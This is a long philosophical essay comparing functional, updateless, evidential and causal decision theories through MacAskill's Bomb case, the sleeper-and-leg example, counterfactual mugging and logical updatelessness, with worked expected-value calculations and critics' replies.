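In Bomb, a case from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent who follows FDT or UDT chooses certain death to avoid a small fee. The agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. If it forecast Right, it put a bomb in Left, and if it forecast Left, it left that box empty. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). It also left a note saying that it had forecast Right and put the bomb in Left.

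The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, she will never meet another agent, and nobody has predicted any of her later choices. She therefore can't earn a reputation or discourage future predictors by choosing Left.

An EDT agent takes Right. Since she can see the bomb, taking Left would be evidence that she will die, and taking Right would be evidence only that she will lose $100. A CDT agent also takes Right. An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. She reasons that if her decision function output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, so the box would be empty and she would keep her $100.

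### The calculation before she looks

Let D be the amount of money that burning to death is as bad as losing, and let e be the predictor's error rate. Suppose that the forecast concerns what she would do on seeing a bomb in Left. If she found Left empty, she would take it, since it would cost nothing. The average costs of the two policies are then

Cost(take Left despite the bomb) = e × D

Cost(take Right if there is a bomb) = (1 − e) × $100

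With e at 10⁻²⁴, Left is the better policy unless D is above about $10²⁶. If D is, say, $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs 10⁻¹⁷ of a dollar on average, compared with almost exactly $100 for taking Right.

| Error rate | Left is the better policy if D is below | FDT and UDT, if D is $10 million | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 | Right | Right |
| 1 in 10,000 | $999,900 | Right | Right |
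| 1 in a million | about $100 million | Left | Right |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about $10²⁶ | Left | Right |

At this value of D, FDT's recommendation changes from Right to Left when the error rate falls below about one in 100,000. EDT's doesn't change, because an agent who has seen the bomb only has to compare dying with losing $100. FDT looks stranger still if the fee is lower. At the original error rate, an FDT agent would rather burn than pay one cent, since a cent is far more than 10⁻¹⁷ of a dollar, the expected loss from a policy of taking Left. She would take Right if she thought death infinitely bad, but then she would also have to give up any amount of money to avoid the slightest risk of dying.

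### Why the case favours EDT

Critics of EDT object that it has agents pay for nothing, as when a homeowner sends $1,000 to whoever sent a letter about termites. In Bomb, the FDT agent gives up her life for nothing. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation much more implausible than the worst recommendations of EDT or CDT.

MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain about the state of the world and what each act would bring her should take the act with the highest utility. A UDT agent also violates it when she leaves the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. But she then usually gets a million dollars that she wouldn't have found with a different policy, whereas the agent facing the bomb gets nothing in return for following her policy.

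One might object that nobody should be completely certain of what is in a box. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that one could restate the principle for agents who are nearly certain. EDT's recommendation doesn't depend on complete certainty. If D is $10 million, an EDT agent pays the $100 as long as she thinks the chance that the bomb is real is more than one in 100,000.

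EDT's defenders can also use Bomb to make a version of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. The June 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* points out that among agents who face the bomb, followers of CDT and EDT survive and followers of FDT die. Defenders of FDT would compare outcomes for everyone who meets the predictor, including the FDT agents who found Left empty and saved $100.

The objection also applies to cases without a gruesome death. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and the victim is certain he will never face a similar situation again. FDT tells him to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

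These cases support updating on one's observations. An agent following MacDermott and colleagues' updateful FDT would take Right, because once she takes the bomb into account, Left means death even if the forecast depended on her decision function. An updateless EDT agent would take Left. Bomb therefore gives no reason to prefer EDT to CDT or to updateful FDT.

### The sleeper and the leg

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* adds an example in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to forecast whether you would painfully cut off your leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. It wakes you only if it forecasts that you would. Its forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and waking up is very good for you. You have now been awake for thirty years. The essay argues that FDT tells you to cut off your leg, and that this is crazy because you are already certain to be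 awake.

Suppose that waking is worth $10 million to you and that losing the leg is as bad as losing $1 million. Before the forecast, the two policies are worth

EU(cut off the leg) = 0.999 × ($10,000,000 − $1,000,000) = $8,991,000

EU(keep the leg) = 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000

FDT and UDT agents therefore cut off the leg. An EDT agent keeps it once she is awake, because losing it would leave her $1 million worse off.

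This case raises a different difficulty from Bomb, although the essay presents the two as alike. In Bomb, an agent who takes Left sees a bomb only if the predictor makes an extraordinarily rare mistake. Here, 999 out of 1,000 FDT sleepers wake up and later lose a leg, so FDT's defenders can't say the situation hardly ever arises. But these sleepers have had thirty years of waking life because of their policy, while 999 out of 1,000 EDT sleepers never wake. In this respect the sleeper is like the hitchhiker who pays her driver after reaching the city, except that nobody receives the leg. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay out of gratitude or honesty can still say the sleeper should keep her leg.

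### Judging the policy instead of the act

FDT's defenders mostly accept that the agent should take Left. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies to MacAskill that an agent who would take Left "virtually never" faces the bomb. It quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's verdict to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, similarly imagines a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet now looks irrational.

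However, the passengers and the gambler chose before they knew the result. The agent has seen the bomb and can still save herself for $100. She is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that this flight will crash, and boards because flying is usually safe.

Demski replies that a description of a decision problem should specify how agents predictably come to face it. He calls this the problem's "construction", and he would judge agents by how well they do across all of it. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor, and taking Left is better in all but one of 10²⁴ runs. If MacAskill had described only a choice between a deadly box and a $100 fee, EDT and CDT would treat it as the same problem as Bomb, but FDT would treat it as a radically different one. Demski also describes Bomb as a single-player game in which Left is part of the best overall strategy, even though Right is the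 best move once the bomb is visible.

MacAskill doubts that agents should judge choices by their prior beliefs at all. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you know that you prefer hummus. He argues that by your prior you should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that a policy can respond to what you learn, and that the best policy by your prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. This answers the example, but it doesn't help with Bomb. Your best policy before tasting the sandwiches agrees with your best choice afterwards because the sandwiches don't depend on a prediction of what you'll choose. In Bomb, such a prediction determines whether the box contains the bomb, so the best policy beforehand differs from the best choice once you know the bomb is there.

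Another of MacAskill's readers suspects that the horror of the bomb distorts people's judgement. He says most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though the risk is negligible. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less accurate. If it errs 5% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $50 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $95. An FDT agent who sees the fine takes Left. This is easier to accept than burning to death, but she still knowingly pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100.

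### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares offers a more ambitious defence in the exchange that MIRI published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. He discusses the termite letter and not Bomb, which came later, but the argument is general:

1. A deterministic agent takes only one of the acts open to it, so it has to reason about impossible situations when it decides. Its decision procedure is useful because it makes choosing badly contradictory.
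2. A predictor has to imagine the agent in various situations before it knows which of them are possible.
3. How the agent would act in those imagined situations determines how the predictor treats it.

An agent can therefore benefit from being disposed to act in a way that would make a bad situation contradictory. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked." Ben Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game theory, where one works out what players would do at a late stage that rational players would never reach.

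Suppose the predictor in Bomb is infallible. It imagines the agent looking at a bomb in Left and finds that she would take that box anyway. A forecast of Right would then be false, so the predictor forecasts Left and leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a bomb, and she saves $100.

One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* thinks the two sides talk past each other because most readers assume that the scene with the bomb is really happening, while a UDT agent's policy covers every situation, including those that the policy itself makes impossible. The scene may therefore exist only in the predictor's imagination. Another commenter objected that anything happening to an agent is real by definition. The reply was that we can ask how someone would react to seeing the sky turn green, and the person in that question sees a green sky even though this never happens.

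The argument works for an infallible predictor, but MacAskill's predictor can make mistakes. If the agent sees a bomb and takes Left, she dies and the prediction was wrong, but there is no contradiction. Soares describes the agent who holds the termite letter as not yet sure whether she is in a contradictory universe. An agent who sees the bomb and knows that the predictor can err has no reason for this doubt, because her situation is consistent whichever box she takes.

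One of MacAskill's readers suggested that decisions are for making bad outcomes *unlikely*. A policy of taking Left does make death unlikely, but this repeats the claim that the situation almost never arises, and the agent still needs to know what to do now that it has.

### Whether she might be the simulation

MacAskill's predictor runs a simulation, and some of FDT's defenders argue that the agent can't rule out being that simulation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) illustrates this with someone who wakes in one of two identical rooms, depending on a coin toss she can't remember. She may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average, and it would be a mistake to decide by asking what she should do if the coin landed tails, because she can't tell whether it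 did. The essay argues that MacAskill makes the same mistake when he says that an FDT agent knowingly burns to death. If the agent is the simulation, taking Left leads the predictor to leave the real box empty.

Whether this is right depends on what the simulation sees. One of MacAskill's readers points out that if the simulation sees an empty box, an agent who sees a bomb can tell that she is real. She can then take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. UDT recommends this policy, so it would agree with EDT.

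If the simulation sees a bomb too, the agent's uncertainty about whether she is the simulation also affects what EDT recommends. Suppose an EDT agent cares only about what happens to the real person and treats her own choice as evidence about the simulation's. If she takes Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, because the real person would see a bomb only after a mistaken forecast. The expected loss from Left is then tiny, while Right costs about $100. This holds whether or not she gives extra weight to histories in which both the simulation and the real person see the bomb. She therefore takes Left, as an FDT agent would, so if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that FDT is better than EDT.

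*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives two answers to the argument. One is that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent, who is conscious, knows that she is real. The 2025 essay implies in reply that an agent who knew whether she was real or simulated might decide differently, which would break the dependence between her choice and the forecast. Yet an unconscious simulation could still follow the same reasoning, including the step "I am conscious, so I am real", and reach the same choice. To rule out the stipulation altogether, one would have to hold that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious, as one of MacAskill's readers suggests.

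The other answer is that a self-interested agent doesn't care what happens to anyone else, even the person she is a simulation of. If she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, and nothing she does matters to her. If she is real, Left will kill her. So she should take Right.

The reader who asked what the simulation sees thinks UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness. UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking any person in them as "me", so a UDT agent has to care about all her copies. He considers this a problem for UDT as a theory for humans, who may well be selfish in this way, but not as a theory for machines, since nobody has to build them with selfish values. Another reader replied that even a selfish person would want to commit, before opening her eyes, to taking Left. But if she hasn't made a binding commitment, she can still reasonably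 take Right when she sees the bomb.

The example doesn't need a simulation. A commenter on the 2025 essay proposes a predictor that carefully analyses the agent's brain instead. The agent then has no particular reason to think she is a simulation, but FDT still appears to recommend Left.

### What the error rate covers

Another commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues instead that MacAskill's description is inconsistent, because the agent can base her choice on the note. She might find no note, a note with a forecast of Left, or a note with a forecast of Right. With two possible acts in each situation, she has eight policies to choose from instead of two.

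Under one of these policies, she always does the opposite of what the note forecasts, so every truthful note reports a mistaken forecast. If the predictor errs at most once in 10²⁴ forecasts whatever the agent's policy, she can receive a truthful note in at most one in 10²⁴ cases. In the commenter's model, notes are equally common whatever the forecast, so almost nobody ever finds a truthful one.

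The commenter concludes that an FDT agent should then take Left if she finds no note, and Right if she finds a note forecasting Right. Her response to such a rare note barely affects her average savings, and taking Right might save her life. On this reading, MacAskill applied FDT incorrectly, and FDT agrees with EDT about the bomb.

This criticism of the original wording is fair, but the case is easy to repair. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) describes a version called "Bomb*", in which the agent sees the bomb directly, without a note or simulation. The predictor forecasts what she would do upon seeing a bomb in Left, and the error rate applies to that forecast. The $100 fee becomes a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. Each policy now specifies a single response to seeing the bomb, so no policy can make every forecast wrong. FDT again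 recommends Left.

A related objection is that an agent who sees the bomb, and knows that she would take Left, should doubt what she has heard about the predictor. Such doubt matters even before she looks. If there is a chance p that the predictor is a fraud who always plants a bomb, a policy of taking Left has an expected loss of at least p × D. With D at $10 million, that exceeds the $100 fee once p is more than one in 100,000, so FDT recommends Left only to an agent who is almost completely certain of the set-up. Few people could be that sure of such a strange story, and an FDT agent who met this predictor in real life would probably take Right.

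### The premise in dispute

Both sides agree on the arithmetic. Before looking into the boxes, an EDT agent who knew how the predictor worked would pay almost $100 to bind herself to take Left. In the repaired version, both sides can also agree that the bomb is real and that taking Left will kill her.

UDT's defenders think that possibilities the agent knows didn't happen can give her a reason to act. EDT's defenders count only possibilities that are compatible with everything she has observed, and in all of these, taking Left kills her. The policy of taking Left would save $100 for each of a vast number of other versions of the agent if they existed, but as the July essay remarks, we have no reason to think that they do.

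Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises, and the same seems true of Bomb. Some people hope to avoid choosing between the theories by saying that they answer different questions. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, for example, Paul Christiano attributes much of the dispute over updatelessness to disagreement about what decision theory is for.

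Guaranteed Payoffs favours EDT in all these cases, but it also forbids the hitchhiker to pay her driver once she is safely in the city. Someone who thinks that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent facing the bomb should take Right therefore needs a different principle. They might say that agents should honour a policy only if they have benefited from it, as the hitchhiker has and the agent facing the bomb hasn't. But the sleeper has benefited too, so under this principle she would have to cut off her leg.

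## Paying for a coin toss already lost

If agents should honour a policy only when they have benefited from it, they also need not pay in counterfactual mugging, one of the problems that led to UDT. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a predictor that never lies tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, so it asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay after tails. She first hears about this after the toss, so she could not have committed to paying beforehand, and she will never meet the predictor again.

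With an infallible predictor, the two policies are worth:

| Policy | Heads (50%) | Tails (50%) | Average before the toss | Once the coin has landed tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An EDT agent refuses to pay. Paying would be evidence that the predictor had forecast payment, but after tails the forecast doesn't affect her money, so she compares losing $100 with losing nothing. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying causes no benefit. A UDT agent pays because she compares the average payoffs of paying and refusing from before the toss. FDT and updateless EDT agents also pay.

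The predictor needn't be infallible for a UDT agent to pay. If it is right with probability q whichever policy the agent has, a policy of paying earns 5,000(2q − 1) − 50 dollars more on average than a policy of refusing, so a UDT agent pays if q exceeds 0.505. An EDT agent refuses even if q is 1, provided she knows she isn't the predictor's simulation.

Paying is harder to defend here than in the earlier cases. The hitchhiker who pays her driver is alive because of her policy, and an agent who would take the box even with a bomb in it almost never finds a bomb there. But half of the UDT agents who meet Nesov's predictor lose $100 and get nothing for it, and they would also pay $9,999 if asked. Nesov's readers soon proposed versions with higher stakes. In one, the predictor would have filled ten regions the size of the observable universe with the best possible things, and it now asks the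 agent to blow up the region she lives in. Another reader replied that anyone who hears this request has more likely gone mad than met an honest predictor. That may be a good reason to refuse in practice, but it leaves open what the agent should do if the story is true.

A defender of EDT might call counterfactual mugging unfair. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* counts a problem as fair to an updateless theory if the agent's payoff depends only on what she would do given each possible observation. A problem is fair to an updateful theory only if the payoff depends solely on what she does given the observations she actually makes. Counterfactual mugging fails this narrower standard because the reward after heads depends on what she would have done after tails. But the narrower standard assumes that an agent should be judged only by what she does in her actual situation, which UDT's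 defenders deny.

### Caring about the other branch

People's intuitions about the case depend on how it is described. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if such predictors were a regular part of life. One of Nesov's readers proposed a more ordinary story, in which only two tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you for $100. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Several readers thought you should repay him. However, Bob is a friend who may do you other favours, and unlike the predictor, he has spent $100. His story also doesn't make the prize depend on whether you would have repaid him.

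Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) gives a better reason for paying. Before the toss, the agent cares equally about two branches, what would happen after heads and what would happen after tails. If she updates on seeing tails, she stops caring about the heads branch. Soto compares this to a change in her utility function, which would also turn her against her earlier plans. A UDT agent keeps giving both branches the weight she gave them before the toss. Her defenders can say that learning which branch she is in is no reason to stop caring about the other.

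If the heads branch exists somewhere, as it might under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, paying looks like generosity, because the agent gives up $100 so that somebody very like her gets $10,000. But an EDT agent who believed this and cared about that person would pay too, since paying would be evidence that the other person had received the money. Nesov excludes this motive by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all worlds. UDT and EDT then differ only in whether they give weight to a branch that the agent believes doesn't exist.

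Some defenders say they don't need to care about unreal branches, because they judge an act by the strategy it belongs to. They compare the agent to a poker player who rolls dice to decide whether to fold, then follows the result. But if the player is in equilibrium with her opponent, she expects the same payoff from folding as from the other moves she might have rolled. She therefore gives up nothing by following the dice, whereas the agent who has lost the toss gives up $100 by paying.

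The July essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests treating such choices as cooperation with one's past self. This is less strange than caring about unreal branches, since people often feel bound by old resolutions. However, the agent's past self had never heard of the offer and made no resolution about the coin, so the agent can only honour a commitment that her past self would have made.

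### A digit of pi

A mathematical fact can replace the coin. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even and, if it is odd, gives $10,000 to any agent who would have paid. An agent who hasn't worked out the digit gives each possibility a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950 to her. If she is updateless about logic as well as observations, she pays even after learning that the digit is even.

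This still allows her to learn the digit. Yudkowsky, commenting on Soto's essay, says that an updateless agent can learn anything and responds to what she learns as her past self would have wanted. She can win a bet by saying that the digit is even and still pay the predictor, because she judges both responses by the probabilities she had before she did the calculation.

When a digit of pi replaces the coin, the other branch is impossible. An agent who has seen tails can describe a consistent world in which the coin landed heads, but no consistent world has an odd trillionth digit of pi. UDT therefore has to evaluate counterpossibles, which also cause difficulty for FDT. Soares and Fallenstein think that a decision theory suitable for generally intelligent agents will need an account of them.

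It is also unclear what the agent's prior should be. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume the agent knows every logical and mathematical truth. Such an agent's prior gives the even digit a probability of one rather than one half. By that prior, a policy of paying is certain to lose her $100, so under UDT she should refuse.

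### An agent that can compute the digit at once

An agent who can calculate the digit before choosing her policy seems to do even better than one who ignores it. If the digit is odd, she adopts a policy of paying on "even", which costs her nothing. If it is even, she refuses. On average, this is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying.

Whether she gets the reward depends on how the predictor imagines the other case. Suppose the digit is odd and the predictor wants to know what she would do if it were even. If the predictor changes only what it tells her, the imagined agent calculates that the digit is odd, realises that her situation is hypothetical and agrees to pay. If the predictor also changes the results of her calculations, the imagined agent finds that the digit is "even" and refuses, so the real agent gets nothing.

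The predictor therefore has to decide which parts of the agent's thinking count as calculating the digit. The agent may have several ways to calculate it, some of them disguised, and the digit may be connected to the rest of the mathematics she uses. Two agents with the same policy could get different rewards because the predictor found the calculation in one and missed it in the other. This makes the problem unfair by the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to Newcomb's problem.

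Soto raises this difficulty in a 2023 draft on logical updatelessness, which Soto's CV lists as *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a technical report written with Abram Demski and Alex Appel. The predictor can run the agent's algorithm on a different coin toss and see what it does, but if the bet is on a digit of pi, the algorithm can check the claim for itself, and there is no principled way to choose which part of the computation to alter. There may not even be a fact about what the agent would do if arithmetic were different. In the 2024 essay, Soto says there is growing evidence that the answer depends on how an observer chooses to describe the world.

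One reply treats a logical error as an ordinary possibility. The agent may have miscalculated, or the predictor may have tampered with her reasoning in a simulation, and in either case the digit could really be odd. Suppose she cares about the real agent's money and gives a probability p to being a deceived simulation whose answer earns the real agent $10,000. She should then pay if

p × $10,000 > (1 − p) × $100

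which is true when p is above about 1%. But an EDT agent could accept this argument too, so it provides a reason to pay without requiring updatelessness about logic. It also doesn't apply to an agent who can take in the whole calculation at once and has no doubt about the result.

In another version, the predictor acts before either it or the agent can compute the digit, so it never has to simulate an agent who gets the arithmetic wrong. The predictor estimates how likely the agent is to pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd, and makes that her chance of getting $10 if it is even. Later, everyone works out the digit. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, and refusing is worth nothing. The example works only if the agent really didn't know the digit at the start.

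### Deciding what not to learn from

Several proposals try to give the agent a suitable state of ignorance. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes running a logical induction program for only a short time. The agent uses these early probabilities to choose a policy for responding to the program's later results. This is fairly direct, but it leaves open how short the first run should be. If it is too long, the program will already have determined the digit, and if it is too short, the agent will choose a policy while knowing hardly any mathematics.

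*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that is uncertain about which logical theory is true. The attempt fails because this uncertainty isn't the same as being updateless about the results of computations. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers a substitute that uses a logical counterfactual, so the problem of counterpossibles has to be solved first.

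One of Soto's readers would give up logical updatelessness and have the agent update on her calculations but not on her observations. The agent would then pay after a lost coin toss but not after an unlucky digit of pi, and would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto replies that philosophers such as W. V. Quine have denied that there is a sharp line between truths of logic and truths learned from experience. Soto worries more that other agents might ignore the line and gain from doing so. The reader accepted that the agent would sometimes lose money.

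Even by UDT's own standard, some updating is worthwhile. Suppose the predictor gives payers $2 on one outcome of a fair toss and asks for $1 on the other. The agent may first look at a signal that is right about the outcome 75% of the time. If she ignores it and always pays, she averages 50 cents. If she is willing to pay only when the signal points to the profitable outcome, she averages

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents

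This assumes that the predictor holds the signal fixed when it imagines the other outcome. If the signal would change along with the outcome, she should choose her policy before looking. So she can safely update on whatever the predictor holds fixed, but she has to know what that is.

She can't avoid the difficulty by learning everything and deciding afterwards what to use. Soto points out that this decision would depend on what she had learned. If it didn't, she would be ignoring the information, as an updateless agent does. The 2023 project left what to update on as a "free parameter".

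### The same lost toss, every week

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski argues that UDT is at odds with learning. He imagines that after the first payment, the predictor returns every week forever to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that she would pay after tails.

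A UDT agent never stops paying. Each payment is worth $4,950 by her prior, and nothing she has seen since the toss changes that figure. She spends $5,200 a year and has spent $10,000 by the hundredth week. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once will feel foolish by then. He says anyone who doesn't should imagine that the predictor uses the same digit of pi every week instead of a coin.

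The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports an argument by Yudkowsky that an agent who faces the problem repeatedly should pay, because this improves her chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. If there is a new toss each week, an EDT agent can agree, as long as paying now is evidence that she will pay in future. She would not have this reason to pay if every visit concerned a toss she had already lost.

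In Demski's second example, Lizard World, the agent's prior gave a 50% chance that she would live among lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. She finds herself on Earth instead, where Nesov's predictor asks her for $100. If the lizards' reward is large enough, a UDT agent refuses to pay, even though she knows she is not in Lizard World.

Even if the chance of Lizard World were one in a million and the agent were otherwise certain to meet Nesov's predictor, a reward of about $5 billion would make refusing the better policy. The more worlds a prior includes, the more likely it is that some strange being in one of them offers a reward like this. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she lives in. Demski concludes that when people say UDT solves counterfactual mugging, they assume that nothing else in the prior interferes.

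Demski considers a requirement he calls Eventual Learning. At each time, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs she would have after updating on everything up to some cut-off, and the cut-off moves forward without limit. Suppose it lags 100 weeks behind the present. The agent pays for the first 100 weeks after a lost toss and then stops. If there is a new toss every week, she keeps paying, because the latest toss always falls after the cut-off. She also stops obeying the lizards once she has been on Earth long enough.

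Demski doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and he presents the objection to it in a dialogue with an imaginary critic. The critic argues that UDT departs from the best choice in the actual branch only when the prior contains a good enough reason, so an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning must disregard good reasons. Demski answers that a reason found in the prior isn't necessarily a good one. Philosophers stipulate in their decision problems that the coin is fair and that the agent's prior reflects this, but in real decisions nothing guarantees that the prior is good.

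### Which prior?

The critic also says that an agent must trust her own prior, since it is her most accurate description of the world. Demski replies that Alice can consistently think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers if he has more information and she doesn't know his beliefs in detail. She can trust her own future beliefs for the same reason.

Demski then supposes that engineers know exactly what humans value and are building an AI that follows UDT. They want to give it the human prior, but have only narrowed this down to two candidates. If the AI treated the two as equally likely forever, it might cause a catastrophe by the standard of the correct one, so the engineers would want it to find out which was correct and drop the other. Demski thinks we are in a similar position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse. So an agent might reasonably update on evidence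 about which prior is correct, even if she is updateless about coins.

Whether a UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging depends on her prior. With the original prizes, she pays whenever it gave the rewarded outcome a probability above 1/101, or about 1%. A child who has no idea whether 91 is prime might grow up to follow UDT with her childhood prior. A predictor could then tell her that 91 is 7 × 13, that it would have rewarded her if 91 had been prime, and that she therefore owes it $100. Few people would want her to pay. To refuse, she needs a prior that already contains some arithmetic, and UDT doesn't specify how much.

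One of Nesov's readers asked about a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Nesov's predictor. Suppose the agent is about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability p and Nesov's predictor otherwise. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and one of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. Other readers objected that the agent in the original story has met Nesov's predictor and has no reason to expect No-mega. An EDT agent could use this argument, but a UDT agent could dismiss No-mega only if she had thought it unlikely before she met anyone.

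Demski also reports that Scott Garrabrant and another researcher, Diffractor, suggested that the agent's hypotheses should bargain with each other. A branch that requires too much of the others, such as Lizard World or an endless series of payments, would then get less weight. But the heads branch has nothing to offer the tails branch in return for its $100, so bargaining gives the agent no reason to pay in a single counterfactual mugging. Demski imagines the payment as part of a larger bargain, which he hasn't worked out.

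### An argument from what an agent is

Demski has since made a more careful argument against EDT and CDT, influenced by Soares's idea that decisions make bad outcomes inconsistent. The argument allows some kinds of updating. He starts from what it means to put an agent into a decision problem.

1. EDT and CDT give advice at a *decision-point*, which consists of the agent's current beliefs and desires and the acts open to her.
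2. A decision *problem* should be something more. It is a process into which one can put any decision procedure, and which then produces a course of events and a utility. The process may consult the procedure at several decision-points, including some that a predictor only imagines.
3. It is unfair to give a procedure false beliefs and then blame it for choosing badly. A problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies match what happens when that procedure is put into it. The smoking lesion, which Demski considers ill-posed, isn't calibrated for CDT, because CDT agents would all smoke, with or without the lesion.
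4. Counterfactual mugging is calibrated in this sense. A predictor may ask what the agent would do after tails even when the coin landed heads, as long as tails really is what she sees in the cases where she has lost.
5. The best procedure for a calibrated problem is the one with the highest average utility when put into it. In counterfactual mugging, that procedure pays.
6. An agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's organs work together to keep it alive. Good advice shouldn't set these decisions against one another.

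Demski acknowledges that step 4 depends on what calibration means. On a stricter definition, the agent's beliefs must be accurate every time she is consulted, even in the predictor's imagination. She would then have to allow for the possibility that she is imaginary, which could lead an updateful theory to the right answer. Demski prefers the looser definition because it covers more problems, though he thinks the two may turn out to be equivalent. He also considers it a real drawback of UDT that a decision problem doesn't specify which prior to use, while EDT needs only the agent's present beliefs.

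A defender of EDT is likely to object to step 5. UDT tells the agent to average over both outcomes of the toss, and the defender refuses to do so once she knows that the coin landed tails. The argument against EDT must therefore rest largely on step 6.

As a rough test for conflict between an agent's decisions, Demski asks whether some other procedure would do better at one decision-point and no worse at any other. Refusing seems acceptable by this test in Nesov's problem, because an agent who has lost the toss would be $100 worse off by paying. Paying easily passes the test in a symmetric version of the problem. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who pay always end up with $9,900, while those who refuse get nothing.

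But an EDT agent can also do well in the symmetric version. She has seen how the coin landed, but she normally regards paying now as evidence that she would have paid after the other result, and she pays if doing so raises that probability by more than one percentage point. The requirement that an agent's decisions shouldn't conflict therefore most clearly supports paying in a case where an EDT agent usually pays too, and it doesn't settle the case where EDT and UDT differ.

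Demski's account of shared purpose leaves room for refusing to pay. If an agent is uncertain about what she ultimately cares about, her different decision-points may share a purpose without sharing all their beliefs. For example, she might care about whichever world turns out to be real. She would then learn which world she cares about by learning how the coin landed, and she could refuse without working against herself. If she is already certain of everything she cares about, updatelessness follows. Demski says he hasn't fully worked out this part of the theory.

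### The case for refusing

Someone who refuses can accept that a policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss, and she would have committed to it if anyone had asked her beforehand. But nobody did, and paying now benefits only the predictor in the actual world. If she wants to help people, she can give the $100 to an actual person instead.

Soto also argues that a UDT agent may be unable to recover from a bad prior. An EDT agent who starts with foolish beliefs can drop them as evidence comes in, but a UDT agent may recognise that they were foolish and still keep making sacrifices for the worlds they describe. Soto expects a prior to miss a great deal in a complicated world, especially one that contains other agents, who may also lock themselves into harmful early commitments. In replies to readers, Soto grants that UDT is right for someone who only wants to maximise expected value according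 to their prior, but questions whether that is a good picture of rational choice.

UDT's defenders can say a better prior would solve this problem. But an agent chooses a better prior using what she has learned since she had the old one, which is a form of updating. Demski accepts this and looks for a compromise between updating and not updating.

### What unlimited intelligence changes

Greater intelligence doesn't change EDT's advice in counterfactual mugging, because an agent who knows the coin landed tails has nothing more to work out. But it can undermine the reason for paying. Nesov's coin is deterministic. An agent with unlimited computing power and a complete description of the toss could have calculated the result in advance, as she could a digit of pi, so she would never have given heads a probability of one half.

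Without such a description, she can't work out how the coin will land, because both results are consistent with everything she knows. Her own prior is then one half, and the argument for paying is as strong for her as for anyone else. With a digit of pi, only one answer is consistent with what she knows, and she sees it immediately. To find a reason to pay, she would have to adopt the viewpoint of someone more ignorant than she has ever been, and decide how ignorant that person should be.

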